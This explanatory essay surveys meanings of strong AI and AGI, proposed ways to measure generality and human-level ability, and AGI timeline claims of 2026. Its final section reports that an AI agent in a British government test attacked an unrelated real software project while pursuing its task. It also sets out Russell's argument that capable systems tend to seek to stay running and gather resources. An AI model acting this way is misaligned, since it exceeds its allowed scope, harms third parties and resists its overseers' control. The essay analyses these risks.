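# Strong AI, Narrow AI and Timeline Forecasts: Why the Definition Matters

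## What do "strong AI" and "narrow AI" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a letter or reading a medical scan. Writers commonly divide these machines into narrow AI and strong AI. Narrow AI performs one task or a small family of tasks, however well. Strong AI could take a person's place in nearly any task, and people disagree about whether anyone has built it yet. The term "strong AI" has had two quite different meanings since 1980, and it overlaps heavily with a newer term, artificial general intelligence (AGI).

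"Strong AI" here means an AI that is general, self-motivated and roughly human-level. It can do many kinds of task, sets its own subgoals and pursues them over many steps without a person directing each one, and performs about as well as people do. The definition does not require consciousness, unlike that of John Searle, the philosopher who made the phrase famous.

### Two senses of "strong AI"

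In *Minds, brains, and programs*, John Searle (1980) used "strong AI" to name a claim that he meant to refute. The claim is that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", that it literally understands things, and that its program also explains how people understand them. He did not object to what he called "weak" AI, which treats the computer as a useful tool for studying the mind.

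Searle's main example was the work of Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Schank's programs could correctly answer questions such as whether he ate the hamburger, even though the story never gives the answer outright. To test whether that amounts to understanding, Searle imagined himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he sends back answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. He concluded that the computer understands nothing either, since he has done everything it does. Some critics replied that the man is only a part, and that the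 whole system of man, rules and paper does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Philosophers still argue about Searle's Chinese room. Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are perfect. A machine could do every job a person does and still not be strong AI in his sense, and nobody could tell from exam results or sales figures. It is hard to see how anyone would score a forecast of when strong AI, defined this way, will arrive.

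The later sense concerns ability. The inventor Ray Kurzweil set it out in an August 2005 essay for *Forbes*, quoted in *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005). He defined narrow AI as machine intelligence that "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks", and his examples were programs that route phone calls, diagnose heart disease and land aircraft. Strong AI is machine intelligence "with the full range of human intelligence". "Narrow" therefore refers to the range of tasks a system can do, and a narrow system may outperform people at its own task. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) reports that Kurzweil, in a book also published in 2005, expected narrow AI to "become less narrow" as engineers combined methods, until it reached humanlike capabilities.

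Searle's sense of "strong AI" is still in use. A survey of the field, *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), and an IBM explainer, Bergmann and Downie's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (2024), both reserve the term for machines with real mental states, including desires and self-awareness. Someone who writes that strong AI is impossible may be denying that machines can have minds or that they can do the work people do, and these claims need different arguments.

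### Where "AGI" came from

Two sets of people arrived at the term AGI independently. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. *AGI*, a short guide from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reproduces his definition of such systems as ones that match or outdo the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" calling for human intelligence. In a longer extract on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, Gubrud adds that these systems need not be conscious, so his definition does not depend on Searle's question. He cared that they could replace human brains in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle.

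The term spread by another route. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he thought this "too edgy", because narrow AI is real AI too. He wrote to friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later.

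In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for not keeping "strong AI". Its natural opposite, "weak AI", was a needlessly rude name for existing systems, since one of them, IBM's Deep Blue, played chess well. Searle had also already given "strong AI" a meaning in philosophy. Goertzel was not wholly satisfied with "AGI", because no real system will ever be totally general, but the term distinguished what he wanted to build from what the field was building at the time. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), every AI system in practical use until very recently was clearly narrow, and no serious researcher claimed otherwise.

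"AGI" originally referred to a breadth of ability, without specifying how good the system had to be or how independently it had to act. Later writers have filled those gaps in different ways. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, which is intelligence well beyond that of humans, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious.

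### Three conditions that can come apart

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes AGI as the overlap of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and observes that existing systems often have some of these without the rest. His bar for full AGI is higher than "roughly human-level". It must perform essentially all cognitive tasks at or above the level of top human experts, which he concedes no single human can do. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reviews the literature and finds two properties, generality and agency (the ability to act on an environment). But level of performance should be treated as a separate property, because a system can be general and autonomous and still perform poorly.

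Chess engines lack generality. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but a chess engine can only play chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that even the cleverest one could not find its way to city hall. A chess engine has a goal of sorts, winning, but its designers chose that goal and it never needs to form another.

A chatbot that only answers questions has the breadth the chess engine lacks. It can explain a lease, correct some French and find the error in a proof, often as well as a competent person could. But it lacks self-motivation. It answers a question and stops, and the user supplies the purpose. Aguirre places such passive systems at one end of a spectrum and autonomous agents, which act with little outside direction, at the other. The same model can be at either end, depending on whether engineers give it tools and a program that lets it continue from one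 step to the next. Self-motivation therefore comes partly from how people set a system up, and a forecaster who looks only at the model can miss it.

A simple autonomous robot vacuum cleaner can map a flat, pick the next room and return to its charger when the battery runs low. Nobody directs each step, so in a modest way it sets and pursues subgoals, though its intelligence is nowhere near human level. It is also narrow, so apes are a clearer example of autonomy without human-level intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think apes presumably have general intelligence "despite being bad at spelling", and apes also pursue their own ends.

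"Human-level" is the loosest of the three conditions. People differ enormously at any given kind of mental work, as Aguirre points out, so there is no single human level to reach. A machine is likely to be far better than most people at some tasks while still worse at others. Level also varies independently of breadth. Musser's examples are the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

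### Where language models fit

Those models are the hardest case for the old two-way division. A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, which engineers tune until it predicts the next word of a text well. Described like that, it sounds as narrow as a chess engine, because it has one task and is scored only on that task. In a text that IBM updated in July 2026, Bergmann and Downie classify nearly all current AI as narrow. They describe the apparent versatility of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, as limited to functions close to its main task of predicting words.

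Predicting the next word well can require many different abilities. Continuing a text that breaks off after "17 × 24 =" takes arithmetic, while continuing a detective story just as the inspector is about to name the murderer takes a grasp of the plot. Aguirre argues on these grounds that it is misleading to call language models narrow. He adds that companies then train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing well at a wide range of tasks. Agüera y Arcas goes further and suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to much broader abilities. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived.

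Aguirre makes the stronger case about the word "narrow". The term describes what a system can do, not how many objectives it was trained on. Unlike a chess engine, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can be evaluated in many fields. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reviewed the evidence on the model and found evaluations in mathematics, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity and professional work.

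A better objection from Bergmann and Downie is that a true AGI would learn new tasks from experience, as children and many animals do, whereas current models cannot teach themselves to drive a car. This objection uses another meaning of "general". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality in machine learning and distinguishes the ability to perform many set tasks from the capability to learn any task through training. A language model is clearly general in the number of tasks it can perform, but much less clearly so in its capacity to learn new ones from experience. Aguirre calls such systems "general-purpose AI", a useful label because it acknowledges their breadth without implying the other properties of strong AI.

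### What a timeline forecast is

A timeline forecast spreads probability over the years in which an event might happen. A forecaster might give it a 10% chance of happening by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2060, with the remaining 20% for later years or never. The median date is the first year by which the total probability is at least 50%, which is 2035 in this example. Headlines usually give the median, but it is easy to misread. This forecaster thinks it as likely as not that 2035 will pass without the event. Another forecaster could have the same median but put nearly all the probability between 2033 and 2037, and the two would disagree sharply about how urgent it is to prepare for 2028.

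A timeline forecast is meaningful only if the forecaster defines the event being predicted. Bergmann and Downie report that in an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined estimate was a 50% chance of "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task" by 2047. In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that expert predictors with good track records gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within two to five years, more than a decade and a half earlier than the survey estimate. Some experts may have changed their minds, but the two forecasts also concern different events. Aguirre qualifies his claim with "by some definition" and refers readers to separate forecasts for "weak" and "full" AGI on the prediction site Metaculus.

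Announcements that AGI has arrived have the same problem. After the release of Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same, as a personal opinion. The AGI Society noted that neither specified a definition or a test. Musser wrote that month that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, but that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this an "illusion of consensus", in which a shared word makes people think they share a goal. No one can tell whether a forecaster who in 2020 gave 2026 as the median date for AGI was about right unless they know what the forecaster meant by AGI.

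Definitions also differ in what would count as evidence. OpenAI's charter of 2018 speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which someone could check job by job. METR also lists economic definitions, such as $100 billion in profits or growth of 10% in world output, and the related idea of transformative AI, which means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A machine could have every ability in the charter and meet none of these for years, if firms were slow to adopt it or a government kept it off the market. In a *Forbes* essay preserved in the Kurzweil Library as *Long Live AI* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 10 quadrillion calculations a second by around 2020, which anyone can check against hardware prices. That prediction covers only hardware, though, and Kurzweil himself wrote that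 the controversy had moved on to the algorithms.

Each condition that a forecaster adds to the event can only push the date later or leave it unchanged, because every strong AI is also a general AI, but a general AI need not be strong. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI both general and roughly human-level will exist by 2030 and, if it does, a 50% chance that some such system will also be self-motivated by then. The chance of strong AI by 2030 is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The same beliefs about the technology therefore put the median date for the looser event in 2030 or earlier and the median for strong AI after 2030. Forecasting each condition separately and taking the latest date would not give the date of strong AI, because a single machine must have all three properties. Superhuman chess engines, broad chatbots and self-directing vacuum cleaners already exist, but each is a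 separate machine.

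## How are generality and human level measured, and do today's systems qualify?

Breadth and level of performance both come in degrees, so a forecast of strong AI needs a way to measure each and a threshold for reaching it. Researchers have tried ranking systems against skilled people, giving them adapted intelligence tests, and counting how many moves they need to learn an unfamiliar game. The best models of late 2026 have nearly completed the leading test of fast learning. It is harder to settle whether they are human-level across all areas, because the answer depends on which people and tasks the assessor picks and how the assessor combines the results.

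### Levels of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions of AGI and proposes a grid instead of a single threshold. The grid's two dimensions are performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks it does that well. Generality is either narrow or general, while performance runs from level 0, meaning no AI, to level 5.

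| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
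| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

To rate a system, an assessor would test it on a broad range of mental tasks and find its percentile on each among adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, for example, the assessor would compare the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. The system's level is the highest one it reaches on most of the tasks. In September 2023, the leading chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still at the Emerging level in mathematics and in getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues classed them as Emerging AGI overall.

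"Levels of AGI" treats Competent AGI as the best match for most older uses of the term, including Shane Legg's definition of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. The definition in OpenAI's charter fits Exceptional AGI better, so a forecaster who uses Legg's definition and one who uses the charter's are predicting milestones two levels apart.

It is hard to show that a system has reached a level, because Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most" or which tasks to test. They expect the share to be very high, though probably not 100%. They want the tasks to include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but they don't require physical skills. It is easier to show that a system falls short of a level, because a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't.

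Another objection is that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make this criticism in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and propose five grades based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. The objection is reasonable, because a system that could do half of all office jobs well and the other half badly would not clearly fit either the "narrow" or the "general" column.

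Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale. At the lower levels a person uses the AI as a tool or consults it, in the middle they collaborate, and at the top the AI acts as a fully independent agent. More capable systems can operate at higher levels, but designers can still choose a lower one, so a system could be Expert AGI without being strong AI.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a numerical score for AGI, which it defines as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The score covers ten broad abilities taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory. Each ability is measured with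 adapted human tests and is worth 10 points, so an AI must score the full 100 to count as AGI.

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got the full 10 points each for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about new problems and 6 for hearing. It got 4 each for vision, working memory and retrieving what it had learned, 3 for speed, and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

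The memory tasks are ones that people do every day, such as repeating an address from that morning, summarising the ending of a novel draft from the day before, or formatting a balance sheet by a standard agreed on earlier in the week. GPT-5 failed at these, although it could do university mathematics. Researchers call such a profile jagged, meaning far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Jagged ability explains much of the disagreement over whether a given model is human-level, because people judge the model by different tasks.

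Engineers can work around the gap by feeding the model a whole codebase at once, so that it needn't remember anything, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality, because they take a lot of computing power and fail on work that builds up over weeks.

 

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) calls the lack of continual learning a primary bottleneck on the way to AGI, but says a model combined with external memory, skills and tools can nearly make up for it. A grader then has to decide whether such external storage counts as memory, which affects 10 points of the score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more generally that human psychology fixes the list of abilities, but graders still choose the weights, the memory conditions and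 the rule for combining scores.

The project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since, so its 57% score is a poor guide to the current gap. Hendrycks and colleagues published task descriptions instead of a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a newer model by hand, but two graders may well reach different totals.

### Adding up the parts

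Suppose one system scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth, for a mean of (9 × 100 + 0) ÷ 10 = 90, while another scores 85 in all ten. Only the first qualifies as AGI if the definition requires a mean of at least 90, and only the second qualifies if it requires at least 80 in every domain.

An average score is useful for estimating roughly how much ability machines have gained, while a minimum score for each ability is more useful for deciding whether to leave a machine in charge of an office for a month, where a complete inability to remember the previous day would ruin the rest of its work. Hendrycks and colleagues use the average but warn that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores beside the total.

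There are also rules in between. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. For *n* scores *s*, the formula is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As *p* falls, strong domains compensate less for weak ones. At *p* = 0 it is the geometric mean (multiply the *n* scores and take the *n*th root), and as *p* approaches minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the current figure. GPT-5's score falls to 50 at *p* = 0.5, 16 at *p* = 0 and 0 at *p* = −1. Averaging over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 gives 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

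GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends heavily on how zeros are handled. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati writes the scores as fractions of 1 and replaces a zero with one millionth. Using one thousandth instead would give GPT-5 about 31. Raising its memory storage score from 0 to 30, with nothing else changed, would add 3 points to the ordinary mean but lift the geometric mean from 16 to about 55. The same engineering improvement would therefore look like a small step in steady progress to a forecaster using the ordinary mean and a sudden leap to one using the geometric mean.

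### Learning an unfamiliar game

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can produce skill at almost any fixed task with enough training data. In 2019 he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does.

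The first two tests in the series, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles that are easy for people but were long difficult for machines. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and at least two untrained members of the public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version. Fourati took this as a sign that 24 was a fairer score for the model than 58. But by November 2026 GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page, so agreement with this one benchmark was a weak reason to prefer the lower score.

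ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the human standard for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This excludes people who gave up, so the standard is somewhat more demanding than a typical person's performance.

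Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose fast. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in May 2026. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% two weeks later. In September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%.

The two Astra figures come from different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The best run also cost less with the adapter, about $18,800 compared with $26,100 on the standard harness.

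For a forecast about what AI will do in the world, the higher figure is more relevant because the adapter is closer to what a customer would use. The adapter also seems closer to the conditions the human players had, since a person in the middle of a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. However, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and a common harness allows fair comparisons between companies.

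With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games, but it says this has not happened. Later models have done about as well. By late November, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The leaderboard includes results from both harnesses, but these three are probably adapter scores, since Astra's entry is 99.95%.

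Whether Astra learns "as efficiently as a human" still depends on what one counts. It learns these games in fewer actions than people do, but that count covers only experience inside the game and leaves out everything the model read beforehand. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to devour the entire internet first. Astra is also much more expensive than human players. ARC Prize paid them roughly $12.78 per game attempted, so the price of Astra's best run would have bought about 1,470 human attempts.

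### Human-level compared with whom?

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a successor to its AGI levels, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), with Legg and Meredith Ringel Morris again among the contributors. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these building blocks.

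An assessor would test a system on each faculty with tasks its developers have never seen, give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, and plot where the system falls in the human range. Burnell and colleagues regard a score below the human median in even one faculty as a significant weakness, so in effect they favour judging a system by its lowest score rather than its average.

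Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* does not yet score a real system. Good tests are lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and the paper announced a public contest to design some of the missing tests.

In their 2023 levels, Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the skill in question, whereas Burnell and colleagues compare it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A program that proves theorems better than 99% of adults in that sample but worse than most working mathematicians would therefore be at the 99th percentile on Burnell and colleagues' scale and below Competent on the 2023 levels. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, full marks represent a person with mastery of all ten abilities, which is more than a university degree guarantees.

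Proposed measures also differ in how they treat speed. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours, but they leave speed out of their ten faculties and want assessors to report it separately. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score. GPT-5 lost most of those points because it was slow with images and sound and often took a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode.

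Definitions also differ on whether general intelligence includes physical abilities. Morris and colleagues don't require a body, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they are measuring the mind. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and bodily movement, that are in the human model but not in the ten domains. By contrast, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score in which sensorimotor ability makes up half, so a machine with a perfect mind and no body would score 50%. A forecaster who includes physical abilities has to account for progress in robotics as well as software, and could reasonably give a much later date.

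Tools raise a similar difficulty, because a history test no longer measures a model's memory if the model may search the web. Burnell and colleagues would still assess the whole system, tools included, because customers use the whole system and companies often don't disclose its parts. They admit this is awkward, like saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. To address this, they would give the human participants the same tools.

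### The claims of September 2026

All of these choices bear on the claims that Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman made for GPT-6 Astra. Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He was partly guessing how people will later see this period. In a few years, he said, they may decide that AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) compares this to dating the start of the smartphone era, since the first smartphone lacked most of what phones do today. That is a fair way to talk about history, but nobody can use it to check the claim now.

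The AGI Society tried to check it anyway by comparing Astra's published results with tests that researchers had already proposed. The scores are very uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The Society found no direct evaluation of Astra on some other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

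Astra's 41.4% is the share of tasks it completed or points it earned, not a percentile, so it doesn't show how Astra compares with people. If experienced office workers would score 35% on the same tasks under the same conditions, Astra is above human level there, and if they would score 95%, it is far below. Of the results the Society lists, only ARC-AGI-3 has a human baseline. A baseline is hardly necessary for the mathematics result, since very few people could attempt the problems at all.

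Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The Society also points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra then formalised and verified it, so crediting Astra with both achievements confuses two systems.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, answered Huang with a list of ten varied tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. They had said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The rule is useful because it requires breadth, allows a couple of failures, and predates the model. But ten tasks are a small sample of what people do, and a company that knew the list could tailor a system to it. The choice of tasks also matters a great deal, as an earlier list by Marcus, from 2022, shows. Its five tasks,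 given by Morris and colleagues, include understanding a film, turning written mathematical proofs into symbolic form, and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, which no chatbot can do without a robot.

Other critics questioned the definition. In *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked which humans OpenAI meant by "generally smarter than humans", smarter at what, and with what tools. She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But without a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

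ARC Prize, whose test produced the most impressive result, does not claim that Astra is AGI. In its own report, the foundation explains that the test's games are small, their rules never vary and their goals are closed-ended, unlike most of life. Its president, Greg Kamradt, did call the model a "meaningful step change" in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

On the public evidence, Astra is general in the sense of breadth, far beyond the typical adult in mathematics, and at least as quick as people to learn a small closed game. To reach the Competent level of the 2023 grid, it would have to do most skilled mental work as well as the median person who does that work for a living. The evidence doesn't prove that it does, or clearly show that it falls short. The later models score higher on ARC-AGI-3, but that test has almost no room left to show a difference.

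### Have the goalposts moved?

Defenders of the AGI claims complain, with some justification, that critics raise the bar after every success. Musser writes that after each advance, from chess and Go to chatbots, the field redrew the boundary to keep people and machines apart. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but no system could ever conclusively meet that standard, because a critic can always look for another gap. Morris and colleagues concede that individual humans also perform inconsistently across tasks but are still generally intelligent.

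The opposite reading is that the early tests were poor proxies for intelligence, so it was fair to replace them. People who play chess at world level are usually clever in other ways, so chess looked like a good sign of intelligence until Deep Blue won without being able to do anything else. Alan Turing proposed that a machine passes if a questioner can't tell it from a person in conversation, but Morris and colleagues observe that in practice this test often shows how easy people are to fool. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that models often reach the maximum score on a leading benchmark within two years of its release, sometimes after the answers have leaked into the training data.

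A reasonable way to judge whether critics have moved the goalposts is to check what they said beforehand. ARC Prize announced when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It was already working on a fourth version in July 2026, when scores were low and The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the question of whether they would matter much once models had better memories. Nobody can fairly accuse ARC Prize of changing its mind in September. The same is true of Marcus and Brundage if they keep to their threshold of eight out of ten. A critic who named no test in advance has a weaker case. So does a company that announces AGI without returning to the definition in its own charter, since it may have lowered the standard.

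The next tests look much harder. According to Bauschard, ARC-AGI-4 will focus on invention, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity. Hardly any human could pass the second test, so a system that failed it might still be human-level.

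## Must an AI have motives of its own to be strong, or to be dangerous?

The remaining condition in the definition of strong AI is self-motivation, which an AI can have without conscious desires. A separate dispute is whether an AI without such desires could be dangerous. In 2014 Searle and the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a machine with no real motives cannot turn on people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that to be dangerous, a machine only has to be good at pursuing a badly chosen goal. Russell's account better fits what happened during a British government test in July 2026, when an AI agent trying to finish its assigned task attacked a real software project unrelated to the test.

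### Four meanings of "self-motivated"

Searle took a motive to be a conscious desire. Someone who wants a coffee feels that desire, but in Searle's view a program that prints "I want a coffee" has only printed the words.

In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, treats volition and intent as matters of degree. He thinks that iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner may have more of them than any other robot. It starts on schedule, finds its way around furniture that someone has moved, and circles over a dirty patch until its sensors stop detecting dirt in the suction system. But it reacts to a person exactly as it reacts to a chair, and it does not understand that houses exist. Intent in Brooks's sense therefore depends partly on how much a machine understands of what it is doing.

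The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Russell require only that a machine plans, which means that it predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the action that scores best on some measure. Whether a programmer supplied the measure doesn't matter. Deep Blue planned in this way, though only over chess moves.

People also call a machine self-motivated, or autonomous, when it works for long stretches without supervision. The autonomy scale in Google DeepMind's 2023 levels of AGI describes roughly this. A Roomba works unsupervised with very little planning, mostly by reacting to what its sensors detect. A satnav plans a route across a continent in seconds but then waits for the driver to act.

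Strong AI must combine planning with unsupervised work, but a person may still set its overall goal. Suppose a charity asks an agent to raise more money, and over the next fortnight the agent decides to rewrite the donation page, tests three versions, drops two and starts on the newsletter. Choosing how to pursue the charity's goal is enough to make the agent self-motivated. Testers can observe all of this, whereas they can't observe a conscious desire.

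### Why Searle and Brooks saw no danger

In a review of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Searle argued that a superintelligent computer could maliciously set out to destroy humanity only if its malice were real, and that only something conscious can have real malice. In his view, computers are not conscious and have no beliefs, desires or motivations, so they cannot rise up "all by themselves". He accepted that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human they recognised. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, quoted the review at length in its 2015 reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*.

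Brooks argued on engineering grounds that malevolent AI was most likely centuries away, and that the next thirty years might, with spectacular luck, bring AI with the intentionality of a lizard. Deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, had enabled machines to sort images and predict when a jet engine part would fail. It had not given them goals or wants, or helped them explain how they knew something or what would follow if it were false. A malevolent AI would need all of these, along with a direct understanding of the world, enough insight into people to outwit them, and hands or other tools that could outdo theirs. Brooks thought each of these was much harder than getting a winged aircraft to land on a branch, which had taken over a century of flight.

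Searle's argument shows at most that an unconscious computer cannot be malicious. To conclude that it is harmless, he would also have to show that machines harm people only when they or their programmers intend to. But ordinary software, which has no intentions, can do harm that nobody intended. MIRI gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 2012 when faulty code made millions of trades in forty-five minutes.

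Some of Brooks's claims about machines no longer hold. Language models can now explain their answers and reason about what would be true if the facts were different. They also act through software, so they don't need dexterous hands to affect people. Brooks may still be right that nobody has built a machine with ill will towards people. But the abilities he listed as prerequisites for malevolence are useful for ordinary work, and companies have been developing them for that reason.

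### Good decisions in service of a bad goal

In the reply that MIRI quotes, Russell wrote that the main worry was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By quality he meant how well a decision's expected results score on a utility function, a measure of success presumably set by the designers. He saw two problems. The measure may not match what people value, which is very hard to pin down. Also, a sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in operation and gather resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

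Russell pointed out that when a system controls many quantities but its score depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Take a program that chooses a car's speed, *v* km/h, for a 60 km trip. If its designers score it only on journey time, which is 3,600 ÷ *v* minutes, it will choose the highest speed the car can reach. If they add a penalty for danger equal to *v*² ÷ 120 minutes, it will choose 60 km/h, where the total is lowest, at 60 + 30 = 90 minutes. Neither program has any feelings about its passengers, and the first is reckless only because its score lacks the penalty.

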